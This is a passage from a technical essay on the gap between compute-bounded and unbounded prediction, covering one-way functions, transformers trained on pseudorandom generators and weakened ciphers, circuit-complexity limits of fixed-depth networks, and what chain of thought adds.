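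For every size T, some larger predictor has a loss at most 2ε above that of any predictor of size T, and is also indistinguishable from the truth to tests of about size T. The theorem therefore shows that the two descriptions of the optimum agree if we allow the predictor more computation than the tests and rival predictors. It doesn't show that the best network with a trillion weights passes every test as large as itself.

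Proving that a predictor exists doesn't provide a way to train it either. Hu and Vadhan also prove that an efficient algorithm can construct the predictor from samples, but it needs a procedure that finds a distinguishing test whenever the current predictor can still be improved, and finding such tests may be hard.

### Whether the gap must exist

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) showed in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* that one-way functions exist exactly when universal extrapolation is infeasible. Universal extrapolation means using the first part of a sequence from any efficient random process to estimate the probabilities of what comes next.

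*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability as reverse sampling. Given an output of an efficient random process, the algorithm picks, almost uniformly, one of the random seeds that would have produced it. A predictor could treat the text so far as the output, sample a seed that fits it, and run the process forward to get the next token. If it did this many times, the token frequencies would approach the Bayes-optimal probabilities.

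An algorithm that finds only one matching seed can still predict the wrong token. Suppose four seeds fit the text, and three of them produce a 0 next while the fourth produces a 1. An algorithm that always finds the fourth would wrongly predict a 1. Impagliazzo and Levin solve this by searching for a match within a random subset of the seeds. If a subset containing one in every thousand seeds usually includes a match, the text probably has at least on the order of a thousand matching seeds. By varying the size of the subset, the algorithm can estimate how many seeds fit the text, and how many still fit after each possible next token. Dividing the second number by the first estimates the probability of that token.

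The method also works when the source is unknown. Let M_T(x), a time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior, be the probability that a universal machine running on random bits produces an output beginning with x within T steps. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can estimate M_T(x) to within a factor of 1 + ε for almost all texts from any source that runs within time T. The total loss of the ideal predictor based on M_T exceeds the true source's by at most about the length of the source's program, by the same inequality that gives Solomonoff's guarantee. Without one-way functions, a single efficient predictor could therefore get close to the unbounded optimum on every source that a fast program can sample.

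Impagliazzo and Levin only sketched this part of their argument, and later researchers developed it. In *Learning to Impersonate*, Naor and Rothblum consider an eavesdropper, Eve, who watches Alice and Bob interact and tries to imitate Bob without knowing the secret he shares with Alice. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient Eve can learn to imitate any efficient Bob nearly as well as an Eve with unlimited computation. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) develop a general framework for building strong learning algorithms under the same condition. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, they construct an efficient version of Solomonoff's predictor, assuming that time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is easy to compute. Their algorithm uses part of the past sequence as advice for predicting what comes next.

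There is little room for a case between these two. Håstad and colleagues proved that any efficiently samplable source whose pseudoentropy is noticeably above its true entropy can be turned into a pseudorandom generator. By Vadhan and Zheng's theorem, a noticeable gap between the two optima on a token from an efficiently samplable source is enough to meet this condition. So if efficient predictors fall noticeably short on even one such source, there is another on which they miss almost all of the predictable structure. But Impagliazzo and Levin note that a function might be hard to invert at some input lengths and easy at others, so the choice between cryptography and extrapolation applies separately to each range of lengths.

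### One-way functions and the shortest fast program

Liu and Pass proved that the existence of one-way functions is also equivalent to the hardness of a compression problem. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. For every polynomial step limit at least slightly above the string's length, one-way functions exist exactly when this complexity is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gives the wrong value on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings.

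The generator's million-bit output above has a complexity of only about 256 plus the length of the generator's program, while almost all random strings of that length have a complexity near a million. An efficient algorithm that always computed the complexity correctly would therefore distinguish the generator from random bits. The output's time-bounded entropy is still about a million because the predictor must assign probabilities without being given the seed. Kolmogorov complexity limits only the time to print the string from a given program and seed.

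An average-case algorithm is harder to use against a generator, because it can be right on almost all strings and still be wrong on all the generator's outputs. Liu and Pass deal with this by using generators that add only a few bits to the seed and keep nearly all its entropy. The outputs of these generators make up a large enough share of all strings that the algorithm cannot fail on too many of them. In the other direction, Liu and Pass define a function that runs a program of a chosen length and outputs that length and the result. An algorithm that can invert this function can find the shortest program for most strings by trying every length in turn.

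The equivalence doesn't settle whether one-way functions exist. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm can invert every efficiently computable function, so one-way functions require P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP only implies that some instances are hard, and cryptography needs problems that are hard on random instances. Whether average-case hardness of NP implies one-way functions is a long-standing open question, according to *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Nanashima and Hirahara, 2026). Pessiland is a hypothetical world in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Many search problems would be infeasible there, yet efficient predictors could come close to the unbounded optimum on every efficiently samplable source.

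### From asymptotic theorems to finite networks

The equivalences treat every polynomial running time as efficient. An extrapolation algorithm that took n^100 steps would satisfy the theorem but be useless in practice. Asymptotic definitions also don't directly cover a generator with a fixed 256-bit seed, because trying all 2^256 seeds takes a constant number of steps, however large. We need a concrete assumption for that case, one that limits the advantage any test can achieve with a given amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues' lower bound on loss still holds under such an assumption, because each test in their proof takes little more computation than the predictor it uses.

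Smaller differences in computing power may matter more for neural networks. Finzi and colleagues point to cryptographic constructions that rely on a quadratic limit on running time or a limit on circuit depth, and suggest that such limits may be relevant to transformers. Their theorems cover only the divide between polynomial and larger running times.

Hard sources could also exist but make up almost none of the data, without contradicting any theorem about generators. If one bit in a million of a training corpus comes from a secure generator with short seeds and long outputs, those bits raise the best efficient predictor's average loss above the unbounded optimum by only about a millionth of a bit per bit of data.

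## How trained networks do on pseudorandom data, and how common such data is

If researchers know how a dataset was generated, they can work out its unbounded optimum and measure how close a trained network gets to it. Pseudorandom number generators suit this purpose. Those in everyday software are designed for speed and good statistical properties rather than security, so the theorems about secure generators don't establish how predictable these everyday ones are.

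### Linear congruential generators

A linear congruential generator computes each number from the one before:

x_(t+1) = (a·x_t + c) mod m

Here "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by the modulus m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting at 1 gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then 1 again. Every number from 0 to 15 appears once per cycle, so counting how often each one appears doesn't help predict the next.

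A predictor that knows the modulus can use algebra to work out a and c from three numbers, so it has zero loss from the fourth. Each difference between neighbours is the previous difference multiplied by a, modulo m. The first two differences here are 7 and 3, so a must be 5, the only multiplier below 16 for which 7a leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 16. The same method works for any generator of this kind that has a power-of-two modulus and runs through every value below it, and it takes very little computation.

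Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on such sequences and tested them with values of a and c that were absent from training. A transformer with one layer and one attention head (the part that draws information from earlier tokens) learned the task for m = 2,048. A two-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy for a fixed modulus of 2^32, about four billion. But the networks needed more numbers than the algebraic method requires, and the count grew as roughly the fourth root of m, doubling with each sixteenfold increase.

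This happened because the network learned a different method. In the example above, odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat every four steps. In general, when m is a power of two, the last k binary digits repeat every 2^k steps. The one-layer network attended most strongly to the number 2^k steps back, for the largest k that fitted into the context, and copied its last k digits. Weaker attention to other positions supplied the higher digits. Accuracy therefore jumped each time the context length reached another power of two. Each number in the training data was a single token, so the network had to learn the binary digits.

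For other moduli, the useful digits depend on the prime factors of m. When Tao and colleagues trained on many moduli and tested on new ones, different attention heads grouped numbers by their remainders when divided by different primes. For the modulus 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², disabling the head that tracked 7 destroyed accuracy on the base-7 digits, while accuracy on the other digits stayed above chance. Another head estimated the modulus by attending to the largest numbers so far. When the researchers replaced its output with the output from a sequence of modulus 1,024, the predictions often fell below 1,024. A six-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy on unseen moduli up to about 2¹⁶, given enough context. Networks with fewer than three layers did much worse, and it is unclear whether they couldn't represent the method or couldn't learn it.

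### Permuted congruential generators

A permuted congruential generator keeps the sequence above as a hidden state and outputs a scrambled part of it. One version with a 16-bit state compares the upper eight bits with the lower eight, writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere, and rotates the result by an amount set by the state's top three bits. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, uses a version with a 128-bit state by default.

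Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on this type with moduli from 2^14 to 2^22. Their largest run used 52 million parameters and a dataset of 5.4 billion tokens. To reach 90% accuracy on sequences with new values of a and c, the network needed about half the square root of the modulus m outputs as context, or 128 for a modulus of 2^16 and 1,024 for 2^22. If the threshold is instead a fixed multiple of chance accuracy, the required context grows only as about the cube root of m.

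At m = 2^22, each output has 11 bits. A predictor that only counts frequencies has a loss of 11 bits on every output, however long the sequence. Tao and Barkeshli estimate that about five outputs contain enough information to identify the multiplier, the increment and the state, so the unbounded optimum has almost no loss after that. The network also reaches this loss, or nearly does, but about a thousand outputs later.

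They estimate that a brute-force search takes 3.75·m^2.5 operations, or about 1.4 × 10^17 for this modulus. At ten trillion operations per second, that would take under four hours. By their formulas, the trained network processes a sequence of 1,279 outputs in about 8 × 10^10 operations, but the final training run alone took about 10^19, as many as 90 such searches.

At m = 2^20, a network that started from random weights was still at 4% accuracy on the 640th output after 75,000 steps. Another network of the same size started from weights trained on m = 2^18, with 1% of its early sequences also drawn from that smaller modulus, and reached 97% in the same number of further steps. This is direct evidence for the view that gradient descent sets the limit, because the architecture could hold weights that the first run didn't find. The second network also benefited from its earlier training, so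 the comparison doesn't show that a much longer run from random weights would have failed.

These results support the idea that larger networks can find structure in data that is effectively noise to smaller ones. On the 16-bit generator, larger networks needed half as many outputs as smaller ones to reach the same accuracy. Even when a plain congruential generator with a 16-bit state revealed only the top bit of each number, a network predicted that bit with 95% accuracy after about 256 outputs.

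But the generators in these experiments are far from those in actual use. If the square-root rule held for NumPy's generator, which has a 128-bit state, a network would need about 2^63 outputs as context. Tao and Barkeshli cite a conventional attack that recovers the state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 processor-hours, given the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling rule. So a network's failure on that generator wouldn't show that the data can't be predicted efficiently. And none of these generators is cryptographically secure, so success on them isn't evidence against the assumptions behind Yao's theorem and related results. Tao and Barkeshli leave secure generators as an open problem.

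### Ciphers with fewer rounds

Experiments on weakened ciphers come closer to that problem. A block cipher encrypts a short block of bits by repeating a simple scrambling step, called a round, with different parts of a key. Researchers can weaken the cipher by using fewer rounds, and find how many rounds it takes before a network can no longer tell the output from random data.

Aron Gohr introduced the usual experiment in 2019, using the cipher Speck. The network sees pairs of encrypted blocks, half from messages with a fixed difference between them and half from unrelated messages, and must tell which kind it has been given. In *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a network that saw eight pairs at a time reached 94.95% accuracy on six-round Speck. A version with every weight restricted to −1, 0 or 1, which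 used about a seventh of the operations, still reached 92.21%. Detecting the structure that survives six rounds therefore takes very little computation.

More rounds remove it quickly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks*, tested two ciphers that normally use 32 rounds. The last column of the table shows how far the network reduces log loss on the label "real or random" from the one bit that random guessing gives, assuming the network is equally confident in all its answers.

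| Cipher | Rounds | Accuracy | Bits saved per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon32/64 | 11 | 100% | 1 |
| Simon32/64 | 13 | 71.2% | 0.13 |
| Simon32/64 | 14 | 52.4% | 0.002 |
| Simeck32/64 | 12 | 100% | 1 |
| Simeck32/64 | 15 | 60.4% | 0.03 |
| Simeck32/64 | 17 | 50.4% | 0.00005 |

Adding one round to Simon cuts the saving by a factor of about 80. Scale can move the border here too, but each additional round takes much more compute than the last.

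Networks sometimes find structure that experts' search programs miss. In *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025), Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained networks on the cipher SKINNY and found a seven-round pattern that led to an attack on 15 rounds, one more than the previous record. They then improved the conventional search until it found such patterns too. They don't expect networks to find patterns over many rounds directly, because those take too much data. A 2026 survey, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, also reports that these methods have not worked on properly designed ciphers with all their rounds.

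All these networks had specially prepared inputs. Liu and colleagues even encrypted the two messages in each pair with related keys. An encrypted string on a web page normally appears without a related one, so a language model has much less information to use.

### Which strings separate the two optima

Hashes, keys and encrypted files look alike, but many of them would be no easier to predict with unlimited compute. If a website draws an access key at random, nothing earlier in the text determines it, so the Bayes-optimal and compute-bounded predictors both incur one bit of loss for each random bit in the key. Their losses differ only if the context narrows down the string in a way that no efficient program can work out. The table gives approximate losses under standard cryptographic assumptions.

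| String | Unbounded optimum | Best efficient predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Random 128-bit key, first appearance | 128 bits | 128 bits |
| The same key, copied later in the text | Near zero | Near zero |
| SHA-256 hash of a string shown just before | Near zero | Near zero |
| SHA-256 hash of an unknown random file | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| Prime factors of a 2,048-bit product, after the product | Near zero | Hundreds of bits |
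| 10,000 characters of English, encrypted with a 128-bit key | About 10,000 bits | About 80,000 bits |

The last row assumes that English has about one bit of entropy per character and that the file stores each character in eight bits. The unbounded predictor's total loss is the entropy of the message plus at most 128 bits for the key. If the sender uses a good compressor before encrypting the message, most of the gap disappears. Compression alone creates no gap of this kind, because an efficient program can undo it, though a trained network may not have learned how.

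### How much training text is like this

No published study appears to measure how much training text is computationally unpredictable, though several count related things. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, a 2026 paper, cites a 2019 finding that more than 100,000 GitHub repositories contained exposed credentials. According to the paper, a model can memorise a key that recurs, which lowers the loss without any computation on the key. *WildCode Revisited*, a 2025 study of coding conversations with language models, found real keys in 111 of 209 conversations that a filter had flagged. Neither figure is a share of tokens, and most such keys are probably unpredictable for both the Bayes-optimal and the compute-bounded predictor anyway.

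In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) name hash codes as one source of randomness in web data. They judged that collecting enough real noise from web crawls would take too much compute, so they generated their own.

For a rough estimate, assume that one token in a thousand belongs to a hash-like string, that each of these tokens has eight bits of apparent randomness, and that the context determines 1% of them in a way that only an unbounded predictor can use. The strings then add 0.008 bits per token to the average loss, and the gap between the two optima is 0.00008 bits per token. If the context determined all of them, the gap would be 0.008 bits. The 0.008 bits would be part of the floor of a fitted scaling law whether or not an unbounded predictor could remove them.

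Filters lower the share further. The pipeline behind *GlotCC* (2024), a multilingual web corpus, labels garbled PDFs, binary files opened as text, and text in the wrong encoding.

Random strings could also disturb what a network learns from the rest of the text. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, added random tokens to the training data of small language models. With 5% noise, the loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%, and with 20% noise by about 1%. The loss on the noise barely fell. Zhang, Garg and colleagues found a more serious effect when the noise used only five different tokens. At a noise level of 5%, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters failed to train stably in 15% of runs, while no run on clean data failed. Neither group based its noise levels on a measurement of how much noise real corpora contain.

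### Text that is merely expensive to predict

Much more text may be hard to predict because it took a lot of work to produce. A page may state the result of a long calculation, the output of a program whose code appears above it, or a proof that took months to find. The context determines these results, or at least narrows them down, and no cryptographic assumption implies that predicting them is infeasible.

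Even factoring belongs here when the numbers are small. A program can factor 49990139543, the number in Cao and Vempala's prompt, by trying the roughly 20,000 primes below its square root. This method isn't feasible for a 2,048-bit product of two large primes, but most of the factored numbers in textbooks and on web pages are probably small.

If extra computation could save half a bit on one token in a hundred, text that takes a lot of computation to predict would add 0.005 bits per token to the gap between a limited predictor and the unbounded optimum, about 60 times the estimate above for cryptographic strings. The figures are guesses, but they show why counting hashes wouldn't settle how far apart the optima are on ordinary text. Extra compute also has different effects on the two kinds of text. Doubling it lets a predictor reach results twice as far down a calculation with one step per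 line, but shortens the search for a secure cipher's 128-bit key by only one bit.

### How to measure it

Counting the strings is the easier part. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) checked every document in a corpus of 3.1 billion words of older Polish for scanning errors, using four character tests that take little compute. The tests flagged 1.83% of words in the corpus and 0.26% in a clean collection, so the paper subtracted the second rate from the first to estimate a true error rate of 1.57%. Similar tests could count hash-like strings in a sample of web text and code, before and after filtering.

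A count can't tell random strings from pseudorandom ones, and neither can the loss. For some documents, though, researchers can obtain the missing information, such as the key of an encrypted file or the seed of a simulation. They could measure a model's loss on the document with and without this hint. An unbounded predictor does at least as well on average as one that pays for the bits of the hint and then uses it, so

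gap to the unbounded optimum ≥ loss without the hint − (length of the hint + loss with the hint)

where all the terms are averages in bits. For the encrypted English text, this gives 80,000 − (128 + 10,000), or about 70,000 bits. For a calculation, the hint would be the intermediate steps. These follow from the text itself, so their length doesn't count, and the whole reduction in loss is part of the gap.

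To find out how much of the gap more compute could close, researchers would need to estimate Finzi and colleagues' time-bounded entropy on the same sample at several time limits, with separate totals for each kind of text. If the loss on worked results fell steadily as the limit rose while the loss on encrypted strings stayed flat, limited compute would explain most of the gap on worked results. A flat loss on worked results would be harder to interpret, since the limits could still be too low or training could have failed to find a method that fits within them.

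## What fixed-depth networks cannot compute, and what chain of thought adds

The next token may be the result of a calculation that takes thousands of steps, but a transformer applies the same number of layers to every token. Making the network wider lets it do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because a step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. Circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the logic circuits that can solve them, makes this limit precise. The limit depends on an unproved assumption, as do the results from cryptography.

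### Two kinds of circuit

A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so depth counts the steps that must happen one after another. TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve using NOT gates, plus AND, OR and majority gates with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. Fixing some of its inputs at 0 or 1 turns it into a threshold gate, which outputs 1 if at least k of the remaining inputs are 1.

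The parity of n bits has such a circuit. The first layer contains n threshold gates, which test whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on. A final threshold gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. If the input has three 1s, the first three gates output 1 and the rest output 0, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The result is 1 for any odd count and 0 for any even count, and the circuit has depth two for every n.

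NC1 is the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to log n. Such a circuit can compute parity by finding the parity of each pair of bits, then repeatedly combining the results in pairs, so eight bits take three rounds and a million bits take 20. These circuits can also compute majority, so NC1 contains TC0. Most researchers believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that nobody has even proved that some problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0.

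### From a transformer to a shallow circuit

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had earlier proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that each value in the network has a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length, which is enough to store a position in the text or to average over all positions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual method, which is to build a small circuit for each operation in a layer and then connect the circuits.

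Most operations in a layer, such as multiplying two numbers, taking an exponential or applying a ReLU, act on a few short numbers with c·log₂ n bits in total, for some constant c. These bits have only n^c possible values, so a circuit can compute each output bit with one AND gate for every input that makes it 1 and an OR gate that combines them. This takes polynomially many gates and a fixed depth.

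Attention also has to add as many as n numbers. If they are whole numbers of c·log₂ n bits, their total is at most n^(c+1). For each possible total k, one threshold gate can test whether the sum is at least k. Each bit is connected to the gate by as many wires as its place value, so a bit with place value 8 gets eight wires. No place value exceeds n^c, so the number of wires stays polynomial, and the gates' outputs together determine the exact sum. Dividing one sum by another to get the weighted average is again an operation on short numbers.

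All positions do this work in parallel, so each transformer layer becomes a fixed number of circuit layers, whatever the input length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit. The full proof also has to account for floating-point rounding.

The result depends on the precision. If the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, a transformer can't average evenly over a long text, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that it is then only as powerful as constant-depth circuits without majority gates. With logarithmic precision, the bound is essentially tight, because transformers whose internal vectors may grow polynomially with the input length can compute everything in TC0.

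Parity is within this limit, so the limit doesn't explain why training so often fails on it. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga prove that two is the minimum number of layers a transformer needs to compute parity at all lengths. They also construct a four-layer transformer that does this with ordinary softmax attention and without the impractical assumptions of earlier constructions.

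### Tracking five objects

The standard problem believed to be outside TC0 is to find the final order of five cups in a row after a list of instructions such as "swap cups 1 and 3, swap cups 3 and 5". A short program does this with one table lookup per instruction. An NC1 circuit can repeatedly combine the instructions in pairs, because a fixed 120 × 120 table gives the combined effect of any two rearrangements. A list of 1,024 instructions takes ten rounds.

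David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is NC1-complete, meaning it is in NC1 and very simple circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into it. His proof turns a circuit of two-input gates into a list of rearrangements that has no overall effect if the circuit outputs 0 and moves all five cups around a single loop if it outputs 1.

For an input bit, the list is a single rearrangement that depends on the bit's value. A NOT gate adds the reverse loop at the end. For an AND gate with inputs x and y, suppose x's list produces the loop a when x is 1 and y's list produces the loop b when y is 1. The new list applies x's list, then y's, then undoes x's, then undoes y's. If either input is 0, the rearrangements cancel. If both are 1, the result is "a, b, undo a, undo b", which doesn't have to cancel because the order of rearrangements matters.

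For example, suppose a moves the cup in place 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and b moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The combination moves 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. This is another loop through all five places, so the next gate can use it in the same way. With four cups or fewer, repeating the construction eventually leaves only lists whose moves cancel out.

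The list for each AND gate is up to four times as long as the longer of its inputs' lists. A circuit of depth log₂ n therefore needs at most about n² rearrangements, which is still polynomial. If a TC0 circuit could track five cups, TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. If the classes differ, every fixed-depth, logarithmic-precision transformer gets the final order of the cups wrong on some lists.

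Merrill and colleagues show that following a chess game can be equally hard. They use a notation that gives only the starting and target squares of each move, and place a black rook and four queens in a row. A sequence of twelve moves swaps two of these pieces while White moves a piece back and forth, so a game can encode any list of swaps. Notation that names the moving piece may make the task easier. Tracking a program that repeatedly swaps entries in a five-element list is the same problem. The theorem rules out one-pass solutions that work for all games or programs, but it doesn't establish how often a network would make an error on an ordinary 40-move game.

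Random lists are also hard. We can choose random rearrangements r₁, r₂, r₃ and replace the list g₁, g₂, g₃ with "g₁, r₁", "undo r₁, g₂, r₂" and "undo r₂, g₃, r₃". Every entry is now random, but undoing r₃ at the end still recovers the answer, so a circuit that solved most random lists could be used to solve any list. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on random inputs. For the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps, it cites a proof that the ceiling approaches 1/60, the accuracy of a random guess. The proof also assumes that TC0 differs from NC1.

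A one-pass predictor's log loss on the final order of a long random list of this kind is therefore almost log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits. If the loss were noticeably lower, an answer sampled from the predictor's probabilities would be right more than one time in 60. The unbounded optimum loses nothing, and neither does a linear-time program. The best fixed-depth predictor falls far short of the unbounded optimum on these documents, even though the calculation is easy and involves no cryptography.

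### Recurrent models under the same limit

A recurrent network reads tokens in order and updates an internal state at each one, which seems ideal for tracking cups. State-space models are a simplified version that trains faster. Their state h changes according to

h_i = A_i h_(i−1) + B_i x_i

where x_i is the input at step i and A_i and B_i are matrices. Because the update is linear, we can write the final state without going through the steps:

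h_i = Σ_j (A_i A_(i−1) … A_(j+1)) B_j x_j

The remaining difficulty is computing the matrix products. In the model S4, every A_i is the same matrix, so the products are powers of it. In Mamba, the matrices differ but are diagonal, with non-zero entries only on the main diagonal, so the products reduce to multiplying ordinary numbers. Merrill and colleagues prove that TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of product. In both models, the matrices can be multiplied in any order without changing the product, whereas reordering a series of swaps can change the result. An earlier claim that state-space models can simulate any recurrent network assumed an unlimited number of layers.

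Merrill and colleagues then trained models to combine sequences of elements from three groups, each with 60 elements. The first group was the even permutations of five objects, the second was a group in which order matters but a TC0 circuit exists, and the third was addition modulo 60. They measured the fewest layers each model needed for over 90% accuracy. A one-layer recurrent network was enough at every length tested on all three tasks. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew on both tasks in which order matters, and transformers needed at least as many as the other two. The circuit bound alone can't explain why they needed more layers on the second task, which is in TC0. Either these architectures can't express a fixed-depth solution, or training doesn't find it.

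Two changes to the recurrence remove the limit. One is to apply a nonlinear function at every update, which makes the model an ordinary recurrent network and so hard to train in parallel. The other is to update the state with a full matrix that depends on the token, instead of a diagonal one. The matrix for "swap 1 and 3" can then perform that swap on the state, and the model can still multiply the matrices in a tree of logarithmic depth. A one-layer model of this kind learned all three tasks. As of 2024, it was still unknown whether such models work well at the scale of large language models.

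A smaller change, allowing negative diagonal entries, is enough for parity. If the state starts at 1 and every 1 in the input multiplies it by −1, its final sign gives the parity. Mamba can't do this because its diagonal entries are exponentials of real numbers, which are always positive. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues on linear recurrences with negative eigenvalues as overcoming the difficulty of parity (a diagonal matrix's eigenvalues are its diagonal entries). Even with negative entries, diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, so tracking five objects over arbitrarily long inputs still requires matrices that aren't diagonal.

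### Depth at a given length

None of these theorems gives the input length at which a particular network fails. If input length has an upper limit, a constant-depth circuit could in principle store the answer to every input. A more realistic way to handle long inputs with few layers is to combine instructions in pairs, which halves their number each round. If each round took four layers, a 100-layer network could combine 2^25, or about 33 million, instructions.

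Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that depth proportional to log n is enough for this kind of tracking. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that the proof shows such solutions exist, not that training finds them. In the networks they discuss, each update tends to move the state to a higher layer, until no layers are left.

He and colleagues trained transformers by giving them the correct running result at every position, then measured the longest stretch over which each could track the five objects in one pass. The limit was about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, which is close to twice the square of the number of layers. If the limit grew exponentially with depth, as it does when a network combines instructions in pairs, 8 steps at two layers would become 64 at four and 4,096 at eight. Three small networks are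 too few to establish a growth law, but the results suggest that the trained networks used their depth much less efficiently than the best known construction does.

### Writing out the steps

Chain of thought gives a transformer more serial computation, because each token it writes becomes input to another pass through all the layers. In the cups example, the model can write down the order after every swap, so each pass only has to apply one swap. How much a chain adds depends on how its length grows with the input length n.

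| Length of the chain | What the transformer can compute | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Logarithmic precision |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax attention, logarithmic precision |
| Proportional to n | All finite-state tracking, and nothing that needs much more than n² time | Attention shared equally among the top-scoring positions, logarithmic precision |
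| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | The same |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Softmax attention, logarithmic precision |

A Turing machine is the standard model of a general computer with unlimited memory. The conditions come mainly from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the results for linear and polynomial chains. Their proofs of what the transformer can do assume a modified form of layer normalisation. For logarithmic chains, they proved a looser bound, that the transformer can compute only what is computable with logarithmic memory.

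A chain of thought of logarithmic length doesn't take a transformer beyond TC0. With a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains of length c·log n is polynomial in n, so a circuit can test them all in parallel. For each candidate chain, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the transformer would output after the preceding tokens. The candidate already contains those preceding tokens, so all the checks can run at once. If the transformer always outputs its most probable token, exactly one chain passes.

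Transformers with polynomially long chains of thought can solve only problems solvable in polynomial time, because running a transformer polynomially many times takes polynomial time. They can solve all of these problems by simulating Turing machines. Each token records one step of the machine, giving its new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves along its memory tape. To take the next step, the transformer has to compute the machine's current position and find the last symbol written there.

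Attention can average all the moves so far, but after i steps the average is p/i, where p is the machine's place, so visits to the same place at different times produce different numbers. To remove the i, Merrill and Sabharwal form the vector (p/i, 1/i, −p/i, −1/i) and use layer normalisation to rescale it to length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the places are the same and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can find earlier visits to the same place.

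The construction also shows that an asymptotic result can be far from practical. For places 1,000 and 1,001, the inner product falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10^−13, while 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart. Implemented as written in 32-bit arithmetic, the method would confuse neighbouring places after the first few dozen. Logarithmic precision avoids this by adding bits as the input grows, and a trained network might use a less demanding method.

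### How many steps a chain needs

Amiri and colleagues prove lower bounds on chain-of-thought length without assuming that TC0 differs from NC1. In their model, each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. Computing parity, the median of a list, or the middle digit of a product then takes a chain whose length is at least proportional to the input length. For deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph, the required length is proportional to the number of connections times the logarithm of the number of points.

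The proof for parity fixes some input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Each number inside the network then depends on at most a constant number of the bits that remain free. A chain of T tokens therefore depends on at most a constant times T free bits, and the proof fixes those too. If T grows more slowly than the input, some bits are still free but can no longer affect the answer. Parity changes whenever any one bit changes, so such a chain can't compute it.

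These bounds are worst-case and assume single-position attention, which is a strong restriction. The four-layer construction computes parity with ordinary softmax attention and no chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model allows much shorter chains that training can find. In their experiments on parities of up to 500 bits, transformers succeeded when the chain recorded at least about every third running parity and failed when it recorded fewer.

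He and colleagues found a stricter requirement with five objects. Their networks reached full accuracy only when the chain recorded every running result, and stayed at chance even when it recorded every other one. But a two-layer network can track about eight steps in one pass when it is trained with a label for each step, so the networks probably failed because skipping a step made the task harder to learn, not because they had too few layers.

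On some problems, many short chains of thought can't replace one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies the task of deciding which of two points in a graph connects to a third. If TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length has accuracy approaching 50%, while one chain of polynomial length solves the task. The paper also analyses a simplified model in which each step looks up one point's neighbours. When the graph is two separate paths of L steps each, L − 1 lookups are enough, but with fewer than about half that many the answer is no better than a coin toss, so voting over such attempts doesn't help.

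### A removed ceiling or a time budget

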